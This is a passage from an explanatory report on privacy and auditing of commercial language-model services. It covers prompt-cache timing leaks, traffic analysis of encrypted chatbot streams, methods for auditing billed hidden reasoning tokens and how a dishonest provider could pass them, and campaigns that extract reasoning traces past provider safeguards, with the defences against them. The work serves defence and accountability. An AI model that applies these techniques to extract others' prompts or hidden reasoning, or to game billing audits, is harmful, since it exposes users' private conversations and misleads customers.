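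OpenAI's guide now recommends that developers label each customer's requests with a separate cache key, partly to stop customers from probing one another's prompts. Sun and colleagues tested separate keys in one of the open-source programs. Customers could detect each other's prompts in all three trials when they shared a key, and in none of three when the program gave them separate keys. At the time of the test, OpenAI described the key as a way to direct requests to the right machine rather than as a security barrier.

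### What each fix leaves for an auditor

Separate caches are the best fix for both users and auditors. They end the leak, and an auditor with two accounts can verify this by checking that each account gets cache hits for its own repeated prompts but not for the other's. The auditor needs to see both results, because a lack of hits across accounts could also mean that nothing is being cached.

Separating customers' caches adds more processing when their prompts often begin the same way. Gu and colleagues expected the effect to be small, since strangers rarely send the same long opening. But coding assistants put thousands of tokens of identical public instructions before each user's request. Sun and colleagues modelled traffic of this kind and found that prompts needed 2.29 to 3.14 times as much processing under complete separation. In Yan and Zhang's tests on public prompts, separation increased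 the typical time to first token by about 45% on the 14-billion-parameter model.

A provider can avoid most of that cost by sharing only the public opening and keeping everything after it separate. Sun and colleagues estimated that this would raise costs by 1.7 to 2.5%. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) estimated that a similar design would keep 93% of the benefit of caching. Both estimates come from models or simulations rather than a commercial service, but they suggest that providers can protect private text without giving up much speed. Auditors would have to test with text the provider does not treat as public, or they would mistake deliberate sharing for a leak.

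Gu and colleagues also suggested delaying cache hits until they take as long as misses. The provider would still save computation, but customers would lose the faster responses. Auditors also could not use timing tests to distinguish a provider that had separated its caches from one that still shared them but delayed the hits. If a software update later removed the delay, the leak could return without warning.

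Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, delays only the responses to suspected attacks, which is much better for ordinary users than delaying every response. It looks for an account that tries many different continuations of the same sensitive opening. In one test, the first request for a cached prompt took 150 milliseconds, but responses during an attack took 418. With Mirage in place, the three attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time.

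Mirage would still make an auditor's results hard to interpret. An auditor who tests sensitive prompts could look like an attacker and receive delayed responses. If the auditor tests meaningless text instead, fast responses might correctly show that the provider shares its cache, but not whether the provider protects private prompts.

Other defences interfere less with audits. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) lists random delays and limits on how often each user can send requests. Auditors can usually overcome both by taking more measurements over a longer period, because they control both accounts and can use a new prompt each time. An attacker trying to learn about one existing prompt must finish before it leaves the cache, and each attempt may contaminate the result. However, random delays slow the service for everyone, and neither defence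 removes the leak.

Switching off caching would end the leaks about both prompts and model design, and an auditor could check by looking for any remaining speed-up. But it would be expensive, because OpenAI discounts cached tokens by up to 95%, and few customers would want to lose that discount. Customers can opt out of caching for individual requests on GPT-5.6 and later models.

Delaying responses does not hide cache hits if the API still reports how many tokens came from a shared cache. A provider could also remove these counts, but customers would then find it harder to check their discounts. Keeping the counts and using a separate cache for each customer would be better for users and auditors.

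The cached-token counts are convenient because network delays do not affect them, and OpenAI recommends them for measuring "actual cache reuse". But they come from the provider, and according to OpenAI's guide, they show the tokens billed at the cached rate. Billing at that rate does not guarantee that the server reused stored results or responded faster. In principle, a provider could keep customers' bills separate while its machines still shared a cache, and timing might reveal this when the counts did not.

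Providers could also publish their caching policies, as Gu and colleagues recommend. A company that knew its provider shared a cache within each organisation could put its legal and sales teams in separate organisations. But customers need a way to check such policies. In 2024, OpenAI announced that "Prompt caches are not shared between organizations". This was true of GPT-4o mini, but Gu and colleagues found that the embedding model's cache was shared among all users.

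Even an accurate policy may not protect a reseller's customers. OpenAI could truthfully promise to keep different organisations' prompt caches separate while OpenRouter's customers all shared one organisation, and therefore possibly a cache. To find out, these customers would need to know how OpenRouter connects to OpenAI, or test the connection themselves from two accounts.

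## What eavesdroppers learn from encrypted conversations

A cache can reveal one customer's prompt to another only if they share the cache, but an eavesdropper can learn about a conversation by watching its encrypted network traffic. Researchers have used the size and timing of encrypted messages to identify the topics of conversations and sometimes recover parts of the text.

### What encryption leaves visible

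Web services encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. The ciphers it normally uses do not round messages up to a standard size, so a longer message stays longer after encryption. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) gives the relationship as:

encrypted size = original size + C

Here C is a small constant. When a service streams an answer token by token, an eavesdropper can see the size and arrival time of each token. If the service sent the whole answer in one piece, the eavesdropper would see only a total size and a total time, which would reveal little.

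Suppose a chatbot answers "The lease ends in May." and sends each token in its own message, which also contains 100 bytes of other data. Tokens usually include the space before a word.

| Token | The | lease | ends | in | May | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with the space | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Size of the message in bytes | 103 | 106 | 105 | 103 | 104 | 101 |

An eavesdropper who knows the fixed part can subtract it to get the token lengths. The lengths don't determine the text, since "The plane left at two." would produce the same six numbers.

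Encrypted traffic leaked information before chatbots existed. According to *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), its patterns can reveal which websites people visit, even when they use a VPN or the anonymity network Tor.

### The attacks of 2024

The earliest attacks on chatbots are now mostly of historical interest because the models are old and some providers have since added defences. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) worked out token lengths from the encrypted traffic of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Some services sent the whole answer so far with each new token, but the increase in message size still revealed each token's length.

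Turning lengths into text is much harder. Weiss and colleagues note that "She has a ___ and a ___" has roughly 800,000 possible completions when the first noun has four letters and the second has five. They trained a language model to guess the text, using each sentence as a clue to the next and exploiting the stock phrases that chatbots often repeat. It accurately reconstructed 27% of the answers and inferred the topic of 53%.

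Later that year, *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) described attacks that use timing instead. Speculative decoding and similar methods produce predictable text faster, so the timing of a response varies with its content. In the basic passive attack, the eavesdropper knows that the user will send one of two prompts, has already timed the model's responses to both, and tries to tell which one the user sent. This is a much narrower task than reading an unknown conversation.

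Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie showed that the total response time can be revealing too, according to McDonald and Bar Or. A model takes roughly the same time over each token, so:

response time ≈ time to first token + number of later tokens × average gap

If the first token takes 0.4 seconds, later tokens arrive an average of 0.02 seconds apart, and the whole answer takes 2.4 seconds, the model has produced about 100 tokens after the first. That number can reveal the target language of a translation, because the same text needs more tokens in some languages than in others. It can also reveal which category a model chose for a document, if the model gives longer answers for some categories. Sending the answer in one piece would not remove this leak, since the user would still have to wait for the model to finish.

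### Picking out one topic

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could find conversations about a chosen subject. They studied 28 models from 11 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and DeepSeek. For the sensitive subject, they asked whether money laundering is legal, using 100 wordings sent up to 100 times each, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained software to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and timings of the encrypted messages, and tested it on wordings not used in training.

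Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the software flags. A stricter rule for flagging usually raises precision and lowers recall. McDonald and Bar Or combined the two into a score that is 100% for perfect software and, they say, about 50% for guessing. The best software scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models.

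An eavesdropper monitoring a whole network would find the topic much less often than it came up in the test. The researchers therefore also projected the precision for one relevant conversation among 10,000 others:

| Model | Score | Precision at 10% recall | Precision at 50% recall | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
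| OpenAI GPT-4.1 mini | 98.0% | 100% | 10.5% | 1.0 |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 6.0 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 17.7 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.2 |

For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at every recall level from 5 to 20%. At those levels, an eavesdropper would miss most of the relevant conversations, but every conversation they flagged would be relevant.

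This projection is fragile because the tests used at most 11,716 unrelated conversations for each model, too few to measure a very low false-alarm rate. If the software caught 20% of relevant conversations and made one false alarm in 11,716, then among 50,000 unrelated conversations and five relevant ones it would correctly flag one and wrongly flag about four, a precision of about 19%. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise reading the figures conservatively. They also tested only one topic, and single questions rather than long chats.

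But a real eavesdropper might do better than the test suggests. The software's accuracy kept rising as it received more examples of one model's traffic. An eavesdropper could also watch the same person over many conversations and wait for several suspicious ones.

The researchers began warning providers in June 2025 and published in November. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes. Some others declined to do so, and several never replied despite repeated messages.

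### Defences that stop at the provider's door

Fixes like these may not protect people who use another company's chatbot. In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of running a language-model service and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves.

Many companies build their own chatbots on a provider's API. The provider may pad its messages or put several tokens in each, but the company's server unpacks the tokens and often sends them to the user one by one. An eavesdropper near the user then sees the pattern the provider tried to hide. OpenRouter's customers had a similar problem with shared caches.

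Zhang and colleagues trained software to identify which of ten medical or ten legal topics a conversation was about. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Service | Existing protection | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | None | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | One to three tokens per message | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o API | Usually two tokens per message | 73.0% | 80.7% |
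| Another chatbot built on OpenAI's API | OpenAI's grouping, which the chatbot undoes | 92.0% | 89.2% |

The researchers treated OpenAI's API as unpadded, although McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI added padding in August 2025. The GPT-4o row may therefore overstate what an eavesdropper could learn from the API today. API padding would not affect the last row if the chatbot removes it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to recover whole conversations, including the user's prompt. They collected thousands of sample conversations from the same application, looked for ones with traffic similar to the target conversation's, and had language models write text that fitted the observed pattern. They counted an attempt as successful if the result was at least 50% similar to the original, and reported an average success rate of 95%.

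That figure overstates the danger, because the medical prompts all followed a fixed format and the samples that the system retrieved as a starting point already had a semantic similarity of 0.94 to the real prompts. A recovered prompt could pass the test and still get the patient's symptoms wrong. The legal prompts varied more, so they better show what the method adds. It raised their semantic similarity from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58. The results are good evidence that an eavesdropper can learn the subject of a conversation from its traffic, but weaker evidence that they can read the conversation itself.

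AI agents leak information in a similar way. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. From the encrypted traffic of a single agent, their software identified the team's task 66.5% of the time when the agents talked directly to one another and 78% when a central planner coordinated them. The researchers ran the model themselves, and the software picked from ten kinds of task set in advance.

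Another customer on the same machine can sometimes learn about a conversation without seeing any network traffic. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed that a customer renting one GPU could estimate the length of answers from a model on another, and could often tell when some models had refused a request. The attack works only if the model sends data steadily to the machine's main memory, and it failed against a production system that sent data only in bursts.

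### Padding, batching and injected noise

Providers can disguise the pattern by adding random characters to each message (padding), sending several tokens together (batching) or inserting dummy messages (noise). McDonald and Bar Or measured all three on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly exposed and unusually hard to protect. They tested real padding on Microsoft's service and simulated the other two defences using traffic from OpenAI's service.

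| Defence | Eavesdropper's score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives late and in bursts |
| Dummy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The reductions may be enough to frustrate mass surveillance, even though they look small. In the earlier tests, the attack on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4% with no added protection, but its projected precision was only 2.3% at 10% recall, so almost every alarm would have been false. McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques.

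The risk is greater for someone the eavesdropper already suspects. With the same error rates, precision would be about 70% if there were one relevant conversation for every 100 others, rather than every 10,000. A journalist or dissident under individual surveillance therefore needs stronger protection than the average user.

Padding also doesn't hide timing. Zhang and colleagues simulated padding that left the eavesdropper with only the number of tokens that arrived together. With that information, the eavesdropper did no better than guessing on GPT-4o's API, but still identified the topic 61 to 78% of the time on the researchers' own servers, which used speculative decoding. Pouryousef and colleagues got a similar result for teams of agents. Their software identified 54 to 59% of tasks without any information about message sizes.

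Batching hides some of both signals. For most of the models that McDonald and Bar Or tested, batches of at least five tokens removed most of the risk, though Claude 3 Haiku remained fairly exposed with about six tokens per message. Batching adds a short delay, because the server has to hold the first token until the fifth is ready. In Pouryousef and colleagues' tests, the typical gap between messages was 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model, so the first token would wait about 0.08 to 0.21 seconds. Few readers would mind that, but much larger batches would make the text appear in noticeable jumps.

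Dummy messages work only in large numbers. When Zhang and colleagues inserted copies of real messages at random points, adding 20% more messages reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy by an average of 2%. Doubling the number of messages cut accuracy to between 12 and 39%.

A service could get stronger protection by sending messages of equal size at a fixed rate, but this would use more bandwidth and cause more delay. The eavesdropper would still learn roughly how long the answer was, unless the service also kept sending messages after the answer ended.

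Besides its cost, padding an API's responses creates compatibility problems. Zhang and colleagues point out that it adds nonstandard fields to a format that much existing software relies on, and that popular open-source chat interfaces don't support it. Small companies may therefore need new software before they can protect their users.

### Whether auditors need the same signals

A paying user's software decrypts the stream, so it can discard padding and dummy messages. An auditor still receives the whole answer and can count its tokens, but packet sizes are little help in checking the number of hidden tokens on a bill.

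Auditors can test the defences by recording their own encrypted traffic, as McDonald and Bar Or did when they compared Microsoft's service with and without padding. A successful defence makes it harder to learn about other people's conversations, but anyone can still check that it is switched on.

Sending tokens in batches leaves an outside auditor with less timing information. An answer of 100 tokens has 99 gaps between tokens, but if it arrives in batches of five, the auditor can measure only 19. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) propose using the gaps between tokens to check which model a provider is serving. Even when they made several small models produce identical text on the same GPU, each had its own pattern of pauses and sudden delays. They tested the method on 16 small models and 10 proprietary ones, and report that it stayed accurate over remote connections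 and a VPN.

This kind of audit can run during ordinary use and needs no special prompts, so a provider would struggle to identify the auditor's requests.

But the rhythm depends on the hardware as well as the model. If a provider moved an unchanged model to faster chips, it could look as if it had replaced the model. Pouryousef and colleagues interpret the traffic pattern as a fingerprint of the whole serving system. Their software identified the right model out of ten 93.2% of the time under one set of conditions, but 75.0% after they changed the temperature and 69.5% after they added instructions around the prompts. An auditor comparing a provider's service with a reference copy would often face such differences.

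The auditor also needs labelled examples of every model the provider might be using. For a closed model, those examples have to come from the provider, so the method has the same problem as other tests that rely on a trusted copy. Software that chooses among known models will also pick one of them even if the provider is using a different model.

More recent audits of model identity rely on text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often models give particular one-token answers, which have no gaps between tokens to measure. Across 165 models on OpenRouter, false alarms and missed substitutions each occurred at a rate of 7.3%, and that shared rate stayed below 11% with only about 100 requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) also uses only text. Its method needs 250 requests to the service under test and stored answers from a trusted source, and it can estimate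 the share of requests a reseller sends to a substitute. Both methods would still work under padding and batching, as would earlier text tests such as *API-TAIL*.

Audits based on the time to first token should also mostly work. Batching delays the first visible text whether or not the prompt was in a cache, so an auditor can still compare the two cases. The delay may add some noise, which more measurements would reduce.

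Losing inter-token timing is therefore a small loss for auditors, and the privacy gain for users is much larger. A provider could reduce the loss by letting customers on trusted networks turn batching off, as OpenAI already does with padding. However, a dishonest provider would then see who asked to turn it off, and so which customers might be timing the model.

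## Can customers check the tokens they pay for?

Customers of a reasoning model usually pay for far more text than they can see. The provider hides the reasoning trace, so customers' main evidence for that part of the bill is the token count the provider reports.

### What a wrong count would cost

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million output tokens. A customer receives a 200-token answer, and the usage report lists 2,600 reasoning tokens. The table compares the bill if the reasoning count is correct with the bill if the provider overstates it by 20%.

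| | Correct count | Reasoning overstated by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens | 200 | 200 |
| Reasoning tokens | 2,600 | 3,120 |
| Total output tokens | 2,800 | 3,320 |
| Cost of one request | $0.028 | $0.0332 |
| Cost of a million such requests | $28,000 | $33,200 |

In the second case, the customer pays almost 19% more for the same answer.

These proportions are realistic. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a usage report from OpenAI's o4-mini that lists 2,624 reasoning tokens for a 326-token answer. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher ratios, with averages of 25 to 46 reasoning tokens per answer token across four OpenAI models of the time. One run of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Wang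 and colleagues calculate that misreporting the hidden tokens by 30% could have added more than $12,000 to a bill of that size.

Customers can't check the number of reasoning tokens by sending the prompt again, because a model may reason for longer on one attempt than on another. The lengths of the prompt and answer don't help much either. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* trained a simple neural network to predict the number of reasoning tokens from those two lengths, and its predictions came within 25% of the true figure only 20 to 29% of the time, depending on the type of task.

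### Committing to the hidden text

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that keeps most of the trace secret. The provider divides the trace into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It then uses software that the auditor chooses to turn every token and every block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

Next, the provider computes a hash of each token's embeddings. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the data changes. The provider hashes these codes together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one code is left. It gives this final code to the auditor. If the provider later adds, removes or alters a token, the final code will change.

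If a customer questions a bill, the auditor asks for the embeddings of about a tenth of the tokens in randomly chosen blocks, along with the hashes needed to recompute the final code. If the recomputed code matches, those tokens were in the trace that the provider committed to. The 2,600 reasoning tokens in the example would fill 11 blocks, and an audit would start with three or four of those blocks.

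A provider could still pad the trace with filler before committing to it, so CoIn also checks relevance. Two small neural networks score how well the sampled tokens fit their block and how well the block fits the answer. If the scores are too low, the auditor opens another block. If the trace still hasn't passed when no blocks remain, the auditor flags the provider.

The auditor sees the prompt, the answer, the reported counts and a sample of the trace. In tests on honest traces, the sample covered an average of 38% of the blocks but less than 4% of the tokens. Sun and colleagues found that a language model could use such a sample to reconstruct the gist of a block but not its wording. The provider has to cooperate and trust the auditor with this information, and the customer has to trust that the provider submitted the trace its model produced.

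CoIn detected an average of 94.7% of inflated traces when there were three fake tokens for every genuine one, but only 40.1% when the provider had forged 10% of the tokens. A 20% overstatement could therefore easily go undetected. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that a provider has less reason to cheat by small amounts. The incentive is small for a single request, but in the example a 20% overstatement brings in an extra $5,200 per million requests.

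False alarms are another problem. The two networks wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine blocks and 17% of genuine token samples. The audit as a whole may do better, because the auditor can open more blocks before flagging a provider. But real reasoning contains dead ends that can look like padding. A provider flagged by mistake would have to reveal the original text to clear itself.

### Predicting a plausible count

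Wang and colleagues' method, PALACE, uses a small language model to predict how many reasoning tokens the provider's model used. During an audit, its only inputs are the prompt and the answer, so the auditor doesn't need the trace. The auditor flags reported counts that are too far from the prediction.

The auditor sees only what the customer sees, but training the predictor requires the provider to release sample prompts with their full reasoning traces and answers. The auditor has to trust that these samples are genuine.

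Wang and colleagues tested PALACE on traces from openly released models and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true figure. One version of the predictor, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Type of task | Predictions within 33% | Average error | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 36.5% | 6.7% |
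| Coding | 58.4% | 48.5% | 7.8% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 33.6% | 16.7% |

A single prediction is too imprecise to settle a dispute over one bill. If the auditor predicted 2,600 tokens and allowed a 33% deviation, any reported count from about 1,740 to 3,460 would pass, including the overstated 3,120.

Totals across many requests are more promising, because overestimates on some requests cancel out underestimates on others. For three of the four types of task, the predicted total was within 8% of the true one. A provider that added 20% to every count might therefore stand out over thousands of requests, but only if it had supplied the training data honestly.

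### Why showing the text does not settle the count

Even a customer who could read the whole trace might not know exactly how many tokens it contained. A model might produce "Morocco" as one token or as three ("Mor", "oc" and "co"). The text looks the same either way, so a provider could report three tokens when the model had produced one.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a statistical test for this. The auditor uses the model's token probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would normally need to write a given text. The difference between the reported count and this estimate is the evidence E. The auditor keeps a running score M, which starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

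new M = old M × (1 + λE)

Here λ sets the weight of each answer. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the auditor flags the provider when the score M exceeds 20. If λ is 0.1 and the provider reports two extra tokens for every answer, each answer multiplies the score by 1.2, and the score passes 20 at the 17th answer. Real evidence is noisier, and in the researchers' experiments the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers.

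For a closed model, the provider would have to give the auditor those probabilities. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest that regulators could require this.

Charging by the character would be simpler. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that this removes the incentive to misreport how a text was split into tokens, and that a provider could switch without reducing its average profit margin. Customers can count the characters in an answer themselves, but not those in a hidden trace, so the larger problem of checking charges for hidden text would remain.

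### A plausible count is not a verified one

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested all three methods against a simulated dishonest provider. Heavily inflated counts passed each one.

| Method | What the auditor measures | What remains unknown | Average inflation that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether the submitted text is relevant | Whether the model produced that text | 1,469% |
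| PALACE | Whether the count is close to a prediction | How many tokens the model used | 247% |
| Statistical test | Whether the counts look right overall | Whether each count is right | 50.85% |

Hoque and colleagues call the difference between the second and third columns the "proxy gap". The auditor wants to know how many tokens the model generated, but measures something that usually correlates with that number. A dishonest provider can therefore pass the audit while reporting the wrong number. The provider also supplies much of the evidence, and can often run the audit privately first and submit only a report that will pass.

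At the largest figure, an honest $100 charge for reasoning would become about $1,569, but that figure comes from the most permissive setting. The traces in that test contained two to seven blocks, or at most about 1,800 tokens, and shorter traces generally allowed proportionally more inflation. A trace of 2,600 tokens would probably allow less. The PALACE figure is the rise in the prediction after the provider had tampered with the auditor's training data. Without tampering, the rise was about 30%, which is still more than the overstatement in the billing example. The statistical test allowed the least inflation, but it was the only one in which the auditor could read the whole trace.

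Some repairs help. When the CoIn auditor chose its relevance check only after the provider had committed to a trace, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to 28% or less. A PALACE auditor could train on data from independent sources. But passing a stricter check shows only that a count is plausible, meaning the model could have used that many tokens. In the example, 2,600 and 3,120 might both be plausible. To verify one of them, the auditor needs a record, which the provider cannot alter, of the tokens the model generated.

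Hoque and colleagues conclude that independent checking requires counts tied to trusted execution, the secure hardware behind attestation. A token counter inside such hardware would be enough for visible text. For hidden reasoning, the provider could feed the counter text that the model never produced, so the evidence has to cover the model's computation as well as the counting. A mathematical proof of the computation could replace the hardware, as could a trusted third party that reran the request. Hoque and colleagues did not build any of these systems and do not claim that other kinds of robust audit are impossible.

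A verified count wouldn't guarantee a fair bill either. A provider could secretly instruct its model to write longer answers, and the customer would then pay for real but unnecessary tokens. To rule this out, an auditor would also need to know the model's instructions.

### Evidence from real services

The tests of CoIn, PALACE and the statistical method used simulated cheating, so they show that a provider could overcharge without being caught, not that any company does. The evidence from commercial services mostly concerns resellers.

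In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared the bills from ten resellers with their published prices. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten charged the right amount for the usage they reported. The other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%, while OpenAI's own bill was correct. The researchers also found overcharges for several other models.

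This is good evidence that some resellers send wrong bills, but not that they inflate token counts, because Lin and colleagues calculated the expected price from each reseller's own usage figures. One reseller whose bill matched its prices reported about 365,000 output tokens for a set of scripted conversations that took about 201,000 at OpenAI. It may have served a different model, returned longer answers or miscounted, and comparing its bill with its prices cannot show which.

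In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that services were deliberately lengthening their visible answers. They flagged seven of 15 third-party services but stress that this does not prove intent.

These results also call for caution. Six of the seven flagged services scored exactly at the threshold. All seven advertised GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, while none of the four services offering the older GPT-4o mini was flagged. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using smaller open models, so the newer OpenAI models may simply score differently on the test. Running the test on OpenAI's own API would help to settle this.

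*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one service charged the official price for GPT-5 while returning answers that appeared to come from GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper open model. Its customers would have overpaid even if every token count was correct.

None of these studies shows a provider inflating its count of hidden reasoning tokens. This is only mildly reassuring, because such inflation would be very hard for an outsider to detect. But a large provider has reasons to report honestly, since an employee could expose the fraud, customers could sue, and the provider could openly raise its prices instead.

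For now, customers can cap their possible losses by limiting their spending or the number of output tokens per request, as Chen and colleagues suggest. These limits don't show whether the token count is right.

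## Protecting reasoning traces from copying, and what outsiders lose

Providers hide their models' reasoning traces because a rival that collects enough of them can train its own model on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore give customers at most a summary of the trace. Hiding the traces makes customers' bills hard to check and deprives outside researchers of one of their best ways to study how these models reach their answers.

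### Why a trace is worth copying

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the student in traditional distillation often learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible output. The term now also covers training on text the teacher generates.

During training, the student predicts each token of the teacher's text from the tokens before it. The training software then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a number called the loss:

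loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and pₜ is the probability the student gave token t. The loss is zero if the student gave every token a probability of 1, and it grows with each token that the student gave a low probability.

Suppose the question is "What is the largest prime factor of 2,021?" and the teacher's answer is 47. Its trace might start with failed attempts to divide by 3 and 7, then rewrite 2,021 as 2,025 − 4, or 45² − 2², which equals (45 − 2) × (45 + 2), or 43 × 47. A student trained on the trace can learn from every step, including a trick that works on other numbers, while one trained on the answer alone has only a token or two to learn from and no explanation of where 47 came from.

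Two providers have measured how much better student models do when trained on exact reasoning traces instead of summaries. The Chinese journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic's student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. O’Shei reports that in OpenAI's comparison on coding and defensive security work, exact traces kept their advantage even after a little further training.

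Distillation also has many legitimate uses. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, gives the example of developers who make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers train custom models through distillation.

### The copying campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

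| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replacement answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding and computer vision; later, reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It says it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) called Anthropic's report the most detailed of those from the three leading US companies. According to The Decoder, Google's report described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini.

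These numbers are good evidence of large-scale copying, but weaker evidence that the copiers mainly wanted traces. DeepSeek sought step-by-step reasoning to train on, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. But MiniMax accounted for around four-fifths of the exchanges, and Anthropic lists MiniMax's targets as coding and tool use. A company can copy much of that from a model's visible output.

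The campaign that OpenAI described on 30 September 2026 targeted the hidden reasoning trace, which the company calls protected reasoning. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI first saw suspicious activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the same pattern, and there were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. The 4,000 users averaged only four prompts each over the two days, so a per-account request limit would hardly have slowed them.

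OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot and is unsure whether the rest is connected. It published no technical evidence for this and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot check the attribution from what OpenAI has published.

### What the defences have achieved

OpenAI now checks a model's output, including its commands to other software, for leaked reasoning. It also discards hidden reasoning if someone edits an earlier part of the conversation. O'Shei reports that on OpenAI's own test, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

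If every attempt had the same chance of success, a copier would need about 18,500 attempts to collect 10,000 traces from the older model and about 5 million to collect them from the newer one. Five million attempts would be expensive and hard to hide. But *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, makes clear that the 0.2% is an average. One kind of attack could work much more often than that, and copiers would concentrate on it. A company also can't test for attacks it hasn't thought of, and OpenAI described the method used in July as new.

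Anthropic estimates that its new safeguards cut the number of reasoning tokens real copiers extract by 90 to 99%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This measure is closer to what matters than a success rate on an in-house test, but Anthropic can count only the copying it detects.

许 describes three kinds of defence behind that estimate:

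- **Access:** API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit a conversation's history when they use certain new Claude models. Older models cannot read the new models' reasoning.
- **Filtering:** A classifier looks for attempts to extract a trace and blocks them. Its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.
- **Cost:** Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and Anthropic charges for requests that its most accurate filters block.

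With a false-positive rate just under 0.1%, the filter would block nearly 1,000 of every million harmless requests, and customers would still have to pay for the blocked requests. Researchers who study how a model reasons might be wrongly blocked more often than other users, because their questions can look like extraction attempts. Some developers also have to update their software. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of requests from distillers. It adds that companies have a commercial reason to do nothing about distillers, because they are paying customers.

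### Approximate traces may be enough

Most tests of these defences measure the student immediately after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that this is too early, because a serious rival would go on to train the student with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts each question many times, and the training makes its correct attempts more likely.

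The researchers compared the two kinds of training on three sets of maths problems. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. Distillation made the student models more likely to find a correct answer at least once in many attempts, which gave reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce.

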